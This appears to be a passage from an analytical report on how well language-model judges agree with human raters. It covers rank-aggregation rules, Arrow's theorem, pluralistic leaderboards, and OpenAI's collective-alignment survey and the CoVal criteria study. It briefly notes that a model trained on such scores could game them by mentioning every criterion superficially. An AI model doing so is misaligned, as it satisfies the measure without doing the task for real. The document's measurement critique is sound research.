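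When Omar and colleagues applied this test to 18 models and 20 datasets, the models passed in 35% of cases, or 47% if each model used its best prompting method. One dataset, of labelled images, has known correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree. A random judge is in two of the three pairs of ratings, so it should reduce alpha by about two thirds. If alpha is 0.2, it falls by 0.13, more than the 0.08 allowed. If alpha is 0.1, it falls by 0.07, which is within the 0.09 allowed, so a random judge could pass (author's calculations). In simulations, random judges began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The managers' average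 rho was 0.158. Their alpha may be even lower, because alpha also counts differences in severity as disagreement.

### Splitting items by how much people agree

A single figure for a whole set of items can hide large differences between clear and contested items. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) splits items by how many people chose the most common answer. In one of its datasets, MNLI, five people labelled each pair of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet.

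| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model appears to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. But it does worse than people on the clear items and makes up for it on the contested ones, where people hardly agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues showed that even a random labeller can look better than people if enough of the items are contested.

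Part of this pattern arises because the model was again compared with a majority, while people were compared with each other. On the most contested fifth of the summaries in SummEval, alpha among experts was 0.19 for coherence. Mistral Large reached 0.55 against the experts' median but only 0.36 against a single expert, so about half of its apparent advantage disappears. The selection of items explains some of the rest, since these summaries are in the group because the experts disagreed about them.

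Selection also exaggerates the model's weakness on clear items. People have a perfect alpha there because Elangovan and colleagues chose the items on which all five people agreed, but a sixth person would not have agreed every time. A fairer comparison, using the published figures, leaves out one of the five people at random and keeps the items on which the other four agree. The person left out gives the same answer as the other four on about 92% of these items, and the model does so on about 88% (author's calculation). That gap is four percentage points, compared with 11 in the published comparison.

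Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite *Beyond correlation* to support their use of rank correlations, but they did not split their data this way. Splitting it would show whether Claude follows the managers' average mainly where the managers agree, or also where the average lies between opposing views.

### What "as good as a human rater" means

Each method sets a different standard, and a model can meet one and fail another.

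| Method | What a model must do to be as good as a person |
|---|---|
| One-to-one comparison | Agree with a person as well as two people agree with each other |
| Leave-one-out baseline | Be as close to the group's average as a typical member is to the average of the others |
| Alternative annotator test | Match the rest of the group better than at least half of its members do, or nearly as well |
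| AltRA-Test | Take one of three places on a panel without reducing its agreement much |
| Splitting by certainty | Meet the human standard on clear items as well as on the whole set |

By the first two standards, Claude ordered the advice better than a typical manager. It would probably fail the third standard on raw scores, and the managers agree with each other too little for the fourth to be reliable.

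None of these standards requires a model to reflect the range of opinion in a group. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the average score or, when people choose between labels, the most common label. In simulations of the newer test with two groups with different views, models that followed the larger group usually passed, but models that followed the smaller group rarely did if the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest testing each group separately. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, they propose a stricter version that also fails a model if it makes the panel agree too much.

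## Image models: how a group's ranking is built

When a panel holds opposing views, the larger group usually sets the standard a model has to meet, and in a small panel one person can decide which group is larger. For *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025), Ge, Luo and colleagues asked five members of their research group to rank pictures from eight image generators for each of 200 prompts. They combined the five rankings into a consensus and compared it with scores from three judge models that can process images.

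| Judge model | Tau-b with the consensus | p-value | Pairwise agreement (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.004 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.083 | 0.020 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.045 | 0.133 | 52% |

Kendall's W among the five people was 0.49, which corresponds to a mean rho of 0.36, or agreement on about 62% of pairs (author's calculation, assuming roughly normal scores). On average, two people agreed with each other more than any judge model agreed with the consensus, even though a consensus is usually easier to match than one person. Ge and colleagues broke ties in the judges' scores at random, which lowers the judges' figures somewhat.

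The five raters were all students on the project. The three graduate students agreed closely, but the two undergraduates had notably different preferences, some of which were closer to the judge models'. Whenever the graduate students all ranked a set of pictures in the same order, the method Ge and colleagues used made that order the consensus, regardless of how the undergraduates ranked them. If the group had been two graduate students and three undergraduates, the same judge models might have looked better aligned.

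Larger panels reduce this risk. Suppose 60% of all users share one taste and 40% share another. In a random panel of five, the less common taste would be in the majority 32% of the time. This falls to 15% with 25 people and 2% with 101 (author's calculations).

The human rankings also support few conclusions about the image generators. On prompts that included a picture, the judge models ranked OpenAI's 4o Image Gen clearly first, ahead of Google's Nano Banana. The people's rankings showed significant differences between generators in only 8 of the 28 pairs. Seven of those eight pairs involved Anole, an early open-source model that did worse than all the others.

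### The same votes can have two winners

Ge and colleagues had to choose a rule for combining the rankings. Suppose five people rank three pictures as follows.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | A | B | C |
| Two people | B | C | A |

The simplest rule orders the pictures by average rank. It is equivalent to the Borda count, which gives each picture points for its position in each ranking. The average ranks are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C, so the consensus is B, A, C.

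Majority comparisons rank the pictures by which one most voters prefer in each pair. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and everyone prefers B to C, so the consensus is A, B, C.

Ge and colleagues used Kemeny's rule, also called the Kemeny–Young method. Out of all possible orders, it picks the one with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one person ranking one pair of pictures the other way round. A, B, C has four disagreements, because the two people in the second row each rank two pairs the other way round. B, A, C has five and B, C, A has six, so Kemeny's rule also gives A, B, C. If one picture beats every other in majority comparisons, the rule always puts it first. Checking every order is feasible for eight pictures, which have 40,320 orders, but not for long lists.

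Suppose judge X ranks the pictures A, B, C and judge Y ranks them B, A, C. The table shows each judge's tau with the consensus of this panel, and with the consensus of a panel in which one of the first three people switches to the order B, C, A (author's calculations).

| People ranking A first | Rule | Consensus | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Kemeny | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.33 |
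| Three of five | Borda | B, A, C | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Two of five | Kemeny | B, C, A | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two of five | Borda | B, A, C | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Judge X matches the original panel perfectly under Kemeny's rule, with a score of 1, but poorly under Borda's. Changing one person on the panel lowers X's Kemeny score to −0.33 but leaves the Borda order unchanged.

There is a reasonable case for either winner. A majority prefers A to B, but two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began a similar dispute in the 18th century. One weakness of the Borda count is that B wins only if C is included. Without C, A would have the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Adding a weak image generator to a test could therefore change which of two strong ones comes first, even if nobody changes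 their mind about those two.

### When majorities contradict each other

Majority votes on pairs of options do not always produce a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example, in which three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so any ranking of all three options goes against a majority on at least one pair.

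Neither of the other rules produces a single ranking. All three options have an average rank of 2. Under Kemeny's rule, each person's own order has four disagreements and the other three possible orders have five each, so the three people's orders tie for the consensus. A judge model that ranked the options A, B, C would have a tau of 1 with one of the tied orders and −0.33 with each of the other two (author's calculations). Its score would depend on how the software breaks ties.

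If three people rank three items at random, a cycle like this occurs one time in 18 (author's calculation). Cycles are less likely when people mostly agree, but eight pictures contain 56 sets of three, any of which could form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such problems are not limited to one rule. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more items into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

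- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces an order, possibly with ties.
- If everyone prefers one item to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two items depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count fails the fourth condition, as the example with C showed, and so does Kemeny's rule. The theorem implies that researchers who measure rank agreement must choose between imperfect rules, so they should report which one they used. It does not imply that all rules are equally good or that a group can never have a shared opinion.

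### How much the rule changes measured agreement

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules for combining models' rankings, using the same data for each. Six older models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question, and each then ranked all six answers, including its own. Gao and colleagues combined the six rankings under each rule and compared every result with the same human ranking, the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models.

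The table gives the average tau across questions for four of the rules and for the single model that agreed best with the human ranking, with standard deviations in brackets. Copeland's rule orders items by majority wins minus majority losses. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first-place votes.

| Rule | General knowledge | Chinese exams | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
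| Kemeny | 0.61 (0.24) | 0.34 (0.33) | 0.42 (0.39) |
| Copeland | 0.57 (0.24) | 0.28 (0.30) | 0.37 (0.39) |
| Borda | 0.56 (0.24) | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.34 (0.41) |
| Instant runoff | −0.04 (0.33) | −0.12 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.36) |
| Best single model | 0.53 (0.26) | 0.33 (0.26) | 0.37 (0.30) |

On the Chinese exams and creative writing, the panel beats its best member under Kemeny's rule but not under the Borda count. Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny's rule is the most effective, though it leads Borda by only about three to four points of pairwise agreement.

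Part of Kemeny's lead over Borda may come from how the software handles ties. Gao and colleagues also tested "Kendall aggregation", which they acknowledge is the same as Kemeny's rule when every ranking is complete, but it scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than Kemeny's rule on these three sets. That gap is at least about half as large as Kemeny's lead over Borda. With six raters, three-to-three splits are common, so several orders can tie for the fewest disagreements. Ties may also explain the poor results for instant runoff, since with only six votes, several answers often get no first-place votes.

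Agreement varied much more between questions than between the main rules. For creative writing under Kemeny's rule, tau ranged from −0.60 to 0.87, and the middle half of the questions fell between 0.27 and 0.67. With lists of six items, tau varies widely even when the rankings are random, with a standard deviation of 0.35 (author's calculation).

These figures are also limited because the human ranking is fixed, and nobody asked people to rank the answers to each question. If the lowest-placed model on Chatbot Arena wrote the best story, a panel that correctly ranked that story first would get a lower score for doing so. Averaging over all the creative-writing questions removes much of this problem, and the resulting order has a tau of 0.87 with the human one, matching it on 14 of 15 pairs.

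### Giving minorities more influence

A researcher who wants every group to affect the consensus can change the rule. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, point out that if more than half of the raters give the same ranking, Kemeny's rule adopts it and ignores everyone else. They propose squaring each person's number of disagreements with the consensus before adding them up, which gives extra weight to people who disagree with it a lot.

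When there are only two different rankings, the squared rule gives each one influence in proportion to its support. In one of the paper's examples, rankings of hotels by price and by review score disagree on ten pairs. If price has a weight of 70%, the combined order follows price on seven of those pairs and reviews on three. Kemeny's rule would follow price on all ten. For the five people who ranked the pictures, the squared rule gives B, A, C, the same order as the Borda count (author's calculation).

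Lederer and colleagues consider the original rule suitable for elections and for estimating a true order from noisy rankings. They recommend the squared version when the result should reflect everyone's interests, for example when a hiring committee ranks applicants. The compromise can still be an order that nobody holds.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving large minorities a share of the top places instead. The paper focuses on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which uses a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each AI model a single quality score and predicts every vote from the difference between two scores, regardless of who is voting.

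They illustrate the problem with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in exactly the opposite order. In another, users have ten different rankings, but for every pair of models, the percentage preferring each one is the same as in the first population. The Bradley–Terry order is *a* to *f* in both cases. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three least favourite models of 40% of users. Researchers cannot detect this difference from the totals for each pair, so they need to know which votes came from the same person.

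### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues use local stability, a standard from research on electing committees. The top *k* models are locally stable if, for every model outside the top *k*, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to all *k*. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every *k*.

In the population split 60 to 40, the top three (*a*, *b* and *c*) fail because 40% of users prefer *f* to all three, which is above the limit of 33%. The top two pass because their limit is 50%. Moving *f* up to second place would make the whole ranking stable, since each user's favourite would then be in the top two (author's calculation).

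Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from LMArena data on 20 leading models to test how often this matters. They created a group of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, whose rankings varied around the Bradley–Terry order for that category. When users within each group mostly agreed, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it never failed. Two new ranking methods passed in every case.

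Details published by Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that the overall ranking failed because a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first in the two largest categories, came only sixth overall. Those categories account for 30% of the simulated users, which is above the limits for a top four (25%) and a top five (20%) but below the limit for a top three (author's calculation). Gemini 2.5 Pro itself came first overall, so the users whose favourite was missing may have lost very little. Local stability cannot reflect this because it uses only the order of users' preferences, not their strength.

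The new methods must choose which models each user compares, so they cannot run on votes that LMArena has already collected. They also assume that a user's preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the simulated results. For a full ranking, it allows the share of dissatisfied users to be about 64 times the limit, so it guarantees nothing for a list of 20 models (author's calculation).

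### One consensus or several?

The best argument for a single consensus applies when there is a right answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if people judge a question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time (author's calculations).

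These are the same calculations as for the panels drawn from a population with two tastes. A larger panel outvotes the 40% more reliably in both cases. This helps if the 40% are mistakes, but if they are people with different tastes, a larger panel only makes the consensus more certain to leave them out.

The prompts that Ge and colleagues collected include both kinds of question. One asks for a photograph of a receipt for $277.02 on which the sums add up. Raters who disagree about the sums can check them, and a consensus should remove careless errors. Another asks for a whimsical miniature coffee shop in pastel colours, and two people who prefer different versions may both have judged carefully. A single tau for all 200 prompts combines both kinds.

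Separate rankings for each group avoid this problem but are less reliable, because fewer people contribute to each one. Researchers can also find groups that aren't really there. Five people can be split into groups of three and two in ten ways, so one of those splits may look meaningful by chance. The image study cannot show whether the undergraduates differed because of their experience or their individual tastes.

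For questions of taste, the case is stronger for reporting agreement with each rater, or with groups defined in advance, alongside any consensus. Ge and colleagues reported each rater's tau-b with each judge model, which revealed the split. A company that can release only one model still needs a single ranking, but that ranking isn't necessarily a good measure of what everyone prefers.

A locally stable leaderboard helps people choose which models to try, but it is a poor reference for measuring a judge's agreement with people. In the population split 60 to 40, one locally stable order is *a*, *f*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*. A judge whose ranking matched the majority's exactly would have a tau of only 0.47 with that order, and one whose ranking matched the minority's exactly would have a tau of −0.47 (author's calculations).

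## OpenAI's public surveys: people rank answers to contested questions

OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Many of the rules concern questions of value, on which a single consensus can leave out a large minority. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that compared the Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people. On average, the participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that applied the Model Spec. This figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not define it or report how often the participants agreed with each other.

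### Ranking answers instead of reading rules

The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US, and all could read English. OpenAI showed them specific cases instead of asking them to read the Model Spec. Each case was a synthetic prompt with four possible answers, on a subject where the ideal reply might be subjective. Three answers represented different opinions on how best to reply, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

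A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same four answers according to the Model Spec. The 80% figure comes from using GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker.

One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A lists environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and leaves the decision to the reader. B defends the individual's freedom to choose, C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and D argues that people should stop because cows are sentient. Of the 14 people who ranked these answers, seven put A first, five put B first, one put C first, and one tied A with B.

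OpenAI has released the individual rankings, which cover 1,078 prompts with about 17 people per prompt. Participants ranked each set of answers twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. On the beef prompt, six of the 14 participants' two rankings differed, and one person put C first by personal preference but last for the world. When OpenAI describes the comparison with the ranker, it mentions only people's own preferences.

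In 47% of assessments, participants said the correct answer depended on a person's values or culture, but in 29% they said there was a single correct answer (author's calculation from the published counts).

### What "about 80%" could mean

Agreement between two rankings of four answers can be defined in several ways. The table shows what 80% agreement would mean under five definitions, with chance levels based on the 24 possible orders (author's calculations, ignoring ties).

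| What OpenAI might have counted | Chance level | What 80% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered the same way by the ranker and a participant | 50% | An average tau of 0.6 with individuals |
| Pairs ordered the same way by the ranker and the crowd's combined ranking | 50% | A tau of 0.6 with the crowd, but perhaps only 62% pairwise agreement with individuals |
| Participants whose first choice matched the ranker's | 25% | Strong agreement on the best answer, and no information about the other three |
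| Participants who agreed with the ranker on more than half the pairs | 38% | Average pairwise agreement anywhere from 53% to 90% |
| Participants whose whole order matched the ranker's | 4% | Almost complete agreement |

The 62% in the second row assumes that people split 70 to 30 on every pair of answers.

The last definition is very unlikely. On the beef prompt, the two most common orders each came from four of the 14 people, so no ranking could have exactly matched those of more than 29% of the people. The definitions based on pairs are the most plausible, since a follow-up study by several of the same researchers used both. OpenAI wrote that "people agreed" with the ranker on average, which suggests that it compared the ranker with individuals.

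If so, the figure sets a minimum for how often people agree with each other. A ranker does best by siding with the majority on every pair of answers, so it can match individuals on 80% of pairs only if the majority preference has, on average, at least 80% support. Two people chosen at random would then agree on at least 68% of pairs, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 (author's calculation, giving every pair equal weight). Under this definition, people would be much less divided on the survey's prompts than the subjects suggest.

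The beef prompt is consistent with this. Excluding ties, two participants agreed on 76% of pairs, and the order A, B, C, D agreed with individual participants on 85%, the highest rate possible for any order (author's calculations from the published rankings). A ranker that scored 80% on this prompt would agree with a participant slightly more often than another participant would. One prompt can't represent all 1,078, but the same calculation on the full dataset would give the missing baseline.

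Most of the agreement on beef came from comparisons with the more partisan answers. Thirteen of 14 people preferred A to D, but they split seven to six between A and B. If this pattern is common, a ranker could do well just by always putting the most balanced answer first. If people preferred that answer to each of the other three 90% of the time, and the ranker ordered the rest at random, it would agree with them on 70% of pairs (author's calculation). The Model Spec Ranker's 80% would then show much less knowledge of people's values than a comparison with the 50% expected by chance suggests.

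### Does the agreement come from the Model Spec?

OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. The ranker may therefore have predicted people's rankings partly from that training rather than from the Model Spec's rules. This possibility weakens the conclusion that people agree with the rules, though it wouldn't matter if OpenAI only wanted accurate predictions.

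To separate the two sources of agreement, OpenAI could ask the same model to rank the answers without the Model Spec, and again with some of the Spec's principles reversed. If agreement stayed near 80% in both cases, the rules would explain little of it. If agreement fell a lot, that would be good evidence that the rules matched people's preferences.

The rules also leave room for interpretation. For example, OpenAI notes that readers could rank answers differently under the statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Staff who knew the intended meaning could advise during the final review, but they could not check the hundreds of thousands of rankings needed to develop proposals. The 80% therefore measures agreement with GPT-5 Thinking's interpretation of the Model Spec, and another model's interpretation might produce a different figure.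 OpenAI recommends testing whether it does, and whether some interpretations favour particular points of view.

### Political speech, sex and conspiracy theories

OpenAI also broke the figure down by section of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded how relevant each conversation was to each section, and OpenAI calculated agreement from the conversations with the highest grade. People and the ranker agreed closely on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Their disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

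Agreement can average 80% even if people and the ranker seriously conflict in a few areas. If agreement were 85% on nine tenths of the prompts and 35% on the rest, the average would still be 80% (author's calculation), but people would order most pairs in that last tenth the opposite way from the ranker. The average also depends on how many prompts OpenAI wrote about each subject, so adding more prompts about sexual content would probably have lowered it.

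OpenAI tried two ways of using the disagreements to find possible changes to the rules. In the automated method, a reasoning model analysed them, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that made the ranker's orderings more like people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed.

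The automated method chooses wording by the same statistic that OpenAI uses to measure agreement. If OpenAI measured the revised rules against the same rankings, some of the improvement would come from fitting the wording to those rankings. A fair test would need new prompts and preferably new people.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and adopted only some, so neither method decided the outcome. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, lists a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. It also lists two ideas that had considerable public support but that OpenAI did not adopt at the time: more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. The stated reasons were the risk of individually targeted persuasion and the need for better safeguards. These concerns are reasonable, and a ranking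 of four answers cannot capture them, because participants judged each case separately and did not have to consider what would happen if millions of people received similar replies.

### Turning people's reasons into scores

A ranking does not show why someone preferred an answer. The follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), investigated this using criteria from the original survey. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. Hitzig and colleagues removed unclear and irrelevant entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

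OpenAI published two versions of the data. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, even if they conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Language models helped merge and rewrite the criteria for this version, and people reviewed the results.

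With CoVal-core, an answer's score is the share of the criteria it meets. With CoVal-full, each criterion an answer meets adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and Hitzig and colleagues divide the total by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the effect is small. Sixteen raters count only twice as much as one. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore has the same weight as one that 16 people rated 5 on average (author's calculation).

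Averaging the ratings also removes the most divisive criteria. If eight people give a criterion 10 and eight give it −10, its average is 0, so it has no effect on the score, even though those 16 people may care about it more than anything else in the answer. The score is designed mainly to predict what people want in common, but the published ratings still show where people disagree.

### A test on new answers

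The criteria came from people who had already seen the original answers, so Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers. They used 140 prompts and 982 participants, of whom 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. The new group came from 31 countries.

Each participant ranked three answers to a prompt. One was the crowd's favourite from the original survey, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it. For one rewrite, the model revised the answer up to three times, incorporating another of the crowd's criteria each time. For the other, it made the same number of revisions but aimed only for general helpfulness and clarity.

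Hitzig and colleagues compared the scores with individual choices and with the crowd's order, which they built by averaging the positions people gave each answer. The tau column shows the percentages converted to tau (author's calculation, ignoring ties).

| Comparison | CoVal-full | CoVal-core | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, individual choices | A little over 60% | A little over 60% | A little over 0.2 |
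| New answers, crowd's order | 75% | 76% | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| Original answers, crowd's order | 61% | 58% | 0.22 and 0.16 |

The scores matched individual rankings about equally well for returning and new participants, so they do not merely reproduce the preferences of the people who wrote the criteria. The two versions of the score put about 90% of pairs in the same order, which suggests that four criteria can do nearly as well as fifteen.

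The scores predicted people's preferences better when the gap between two answers' scores was larger, and only slightly better than chance when the scores were similar. A developer could reasonably use a large gap to choose between two answers, but should treat a small one as a tie.

### How 60% and 75% fit together

The scores seem much more accurate against the crowd than against individuals, but both figures can describe the same performance. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair of answers. A score that matches the majority on 75% of pairs will match a randomly chosen person on

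0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

or 60% of pairs. The person agrees with the score either when both side with the majority or when both side with the minority. Even a score that always matched the majority would match individuals only 70% of the time, so 60% is halfway from chance to the ceiling.

Two randomly chosen people would agree on 58% of pairs, because 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. More generally, if a share *s* of people hold the majority view on every pair and a score matches the majority on a share *q* of pairs, then

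match with an individual = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s)

agreement between two people = s² + (1 − s)²

The table keeps *q* at 75% and changes how divided people are (author's calculations).

| Split on every pair | Score and an individual | Two people | Highest possible match with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| 70 to 30 | 60% | 58% | 70% |
| 80 to 20 | 65% | 68% | 80% |
| 90 to 10 | 70% | 82% | 90% |

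A typical person sides with the majority on a share *s* of pairs. Whenever the score matches the majority on a larger share *q*, it predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does, even if it uses no information about the person whose choice is being predicted.

This helps to explain a result from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.4 and a roughly representative group of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose which life they would rather have. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. To do this, the model only has to side with the majority more reliably than one person does, and it doesn't need to understand people better than they understand each other.

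Real pairs of answers do not all split people 70 to 30. If half of them split 55 to 45 and half split 85 to 15, the average majority is still 70%, and a score that matches the majority on 75% of each kind still matches individuals on 60%. But two people would agree on 62.5% of pairs, more often than the score agrees with either of them (author's calculation). If the score does better on the lopsided pairs, as it probably does, it would match individuals more often too. The averages of 60% and 75% therefore don't show whether the score does better than a person.

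Hitzig and colleagues measured human-human agreement directly by taking every two people who had judged the same pair of answers and counting how often they chose the same winner. They plot the result as a dotted line on their chart of the individual figures but do not give its value in the text. A value near 58% would fit a uniform 70 to 30 split and would mean that the scores predict a person's choices slightly better than another typical person does. A value well above 60% would mean that people predict each other better than the scores do.

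### Why the original answers were harder to predict

The scores matched the crowd on only 58% to 61% of pairs in the original survey, even though the criteria came from the same people after they had seen the same answers. Hitzig and colleagues describe this as about four of the six pairs per prompt. More precisely, it is 3.7 for CoVal-full and 3.5 for CoVal-core, and guessing would match three (author's calculation).

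They caution that the two studies are hard to compare because the original answers had a wider range of scores than the new ones. But they also found that larger gaps predict preferences better, so the wider range should have made the original answers easier to predict and cannot explain why the scores did worse on them.

The way they made the new answers is a more likely explanation. They had rewritten one of the three to meet more of the crowd's criteria, so it would usually have scored highest. If the crowd ranked this answer above each of the others 88% of the time, a score that always put it first and ordered the other two at random would match the crowd on 75% of pairs (author's calculation). The version revised only for general helpfulness is a sensible control, and separate results for each pair of versions would show how much the criteria contributed.

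The researchers had designed the original answers, by contrast, to represent different opinions. People who want a chatbot to take a side and people who want it to stay neutral may agree that an answer should cite evidence. A criterion about evidence can therefore identify an improvement to one answer without predicting which of four opposing answers people will prefer. The 75% figure is more relevant to a developer improving an answer that people already like, and the figure of about 60% is more relevant to one choosing between opposing approaches.

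Random variation may also have lowered the original figures. If the wider population splits 55 to 45 on a pair of answers, most of a 17-person panel will favour the less popular answer about a third of the time (author's calculation), and no score could reliably predict those results.

On answers from the same survey, the Model Spec Ranker agreed with people about 80% of the time, while scores based on the crowd's own criteria matched the crowd on about 60% of pairs. It would be surprising if OpenAI's rules described the crowd's preferences so much better than criteria the crowd wrote and rated. The ranker had an advantage because it weighed whole answers, while the scores only added up a checklist. Its previous training on human preferences may also have helped, and the 80% may measure something other than how well the rules describe those preferences. Running the ranker without the Model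 Spec would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the scores can diagnose

Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a diagnostic tool and warn that a higher score is not always better. CoVal's main advantage over a ranking is that readers can see which criteria produced a result. People might prefer one model's answer for its length, its tone or a particular piece of advice, and a ranking doesn't show which.

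In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Thinking met all four criteria in CoVal-core, and the chat version of GPT-5 met two. The chat version did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love, and did not offer enough conversation starters and a script. If someone who considers the advice about unconditional love inappropriate removed that criterion, GPT-5 Thinking would still lead by three criteria to two (author's calculation).

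Readers can also check whether the labels are right, which they couldn't do with a single preference score. One generous label gave the chat version credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, but its answer only urges kindness and leaves a blank for the family's own belief. Without that credit, it would have met one criterion instead of two. A stricter label, in an example about using forged documents to adopt a child, gave the same model no credit for explaining the illegality and risks. Its answer called the plan illegal everywhere and dangerous for the child, but didn't mention penalties.

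These scores are easy to confuse with agreement figures. Hitzig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and concluded from scores well above 50% that the models largely matched the crowd's preferences. But a score of 50% on CoVal-core means that an answer met half of the criteria, not that it performed at chance, and whether that is good depends on how demanding the criteria are. Differences between the models are more informative. The reasoning versions scored higher than the chat versions, and an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests scored lowest.

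Training a model to maximise the scores would be risky. Hitzig and colleagues point out that a model could learn to mention every criterion superficially, and that some criteria may reflect prejudice or conflict with safety rules. The scoring system also favours long answers when there are many points to cover.

### Who decides when people disagree

OpenAI wants public input to make its decisions about model behaviour more legitimate. High agreement does little for legitimacy if the public has no control over how the results are used. OpenAI chose the prompts, the participants and the ranker, and its staff decided which changes to adopt. The participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have endorsed them. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations, and adds that a process with many automated parts may not count as legitimate if people find it too hard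 to interpret.

The sample is also limited. Participants had to read English, which excluded most of the world's population, and about 1,000 people cannot represent everyone affected by the rules. OpenAI had said that earlier pilot studies of a similar size did not yet reflect broad perspectives. More participants would reduce random error but would not correct the bias from who can take part or which questions OpenAI asks.

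OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a good case for publishing the rules anyway. Intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values, so people need explicit rules that they can criticise and change. OpenAI describes collective alignment as one way to gather such criticism, while a broad group of its own staff approves the final text. As a form of consultation, the survey can show where the rules conflict with public preferences, but it does not give the public authority over the rules.

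Even if the public had more authority, people would still disagree, and an average can hide whose answers a score fails to match. Suppose again that every pair of answers splits people 70 to 30 and a score matches the majority on 75% of pairs. If different people are in the minority each time, the score can match everyone on 60% of pairs. If the same 30% are always in the minority, the average is still 60%, but the score matches them on only 25% of pairs and everyone else on 75% (author's calculation).

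Researchers could use the public data to look for such a group by calculating agreement separately for each participant. With at most 20 prompts per person, they would have to allow for chance and for people whose preferences would change if they were asked again. They could also compare countries or age groups defined in advance, although some countries had very few participants.

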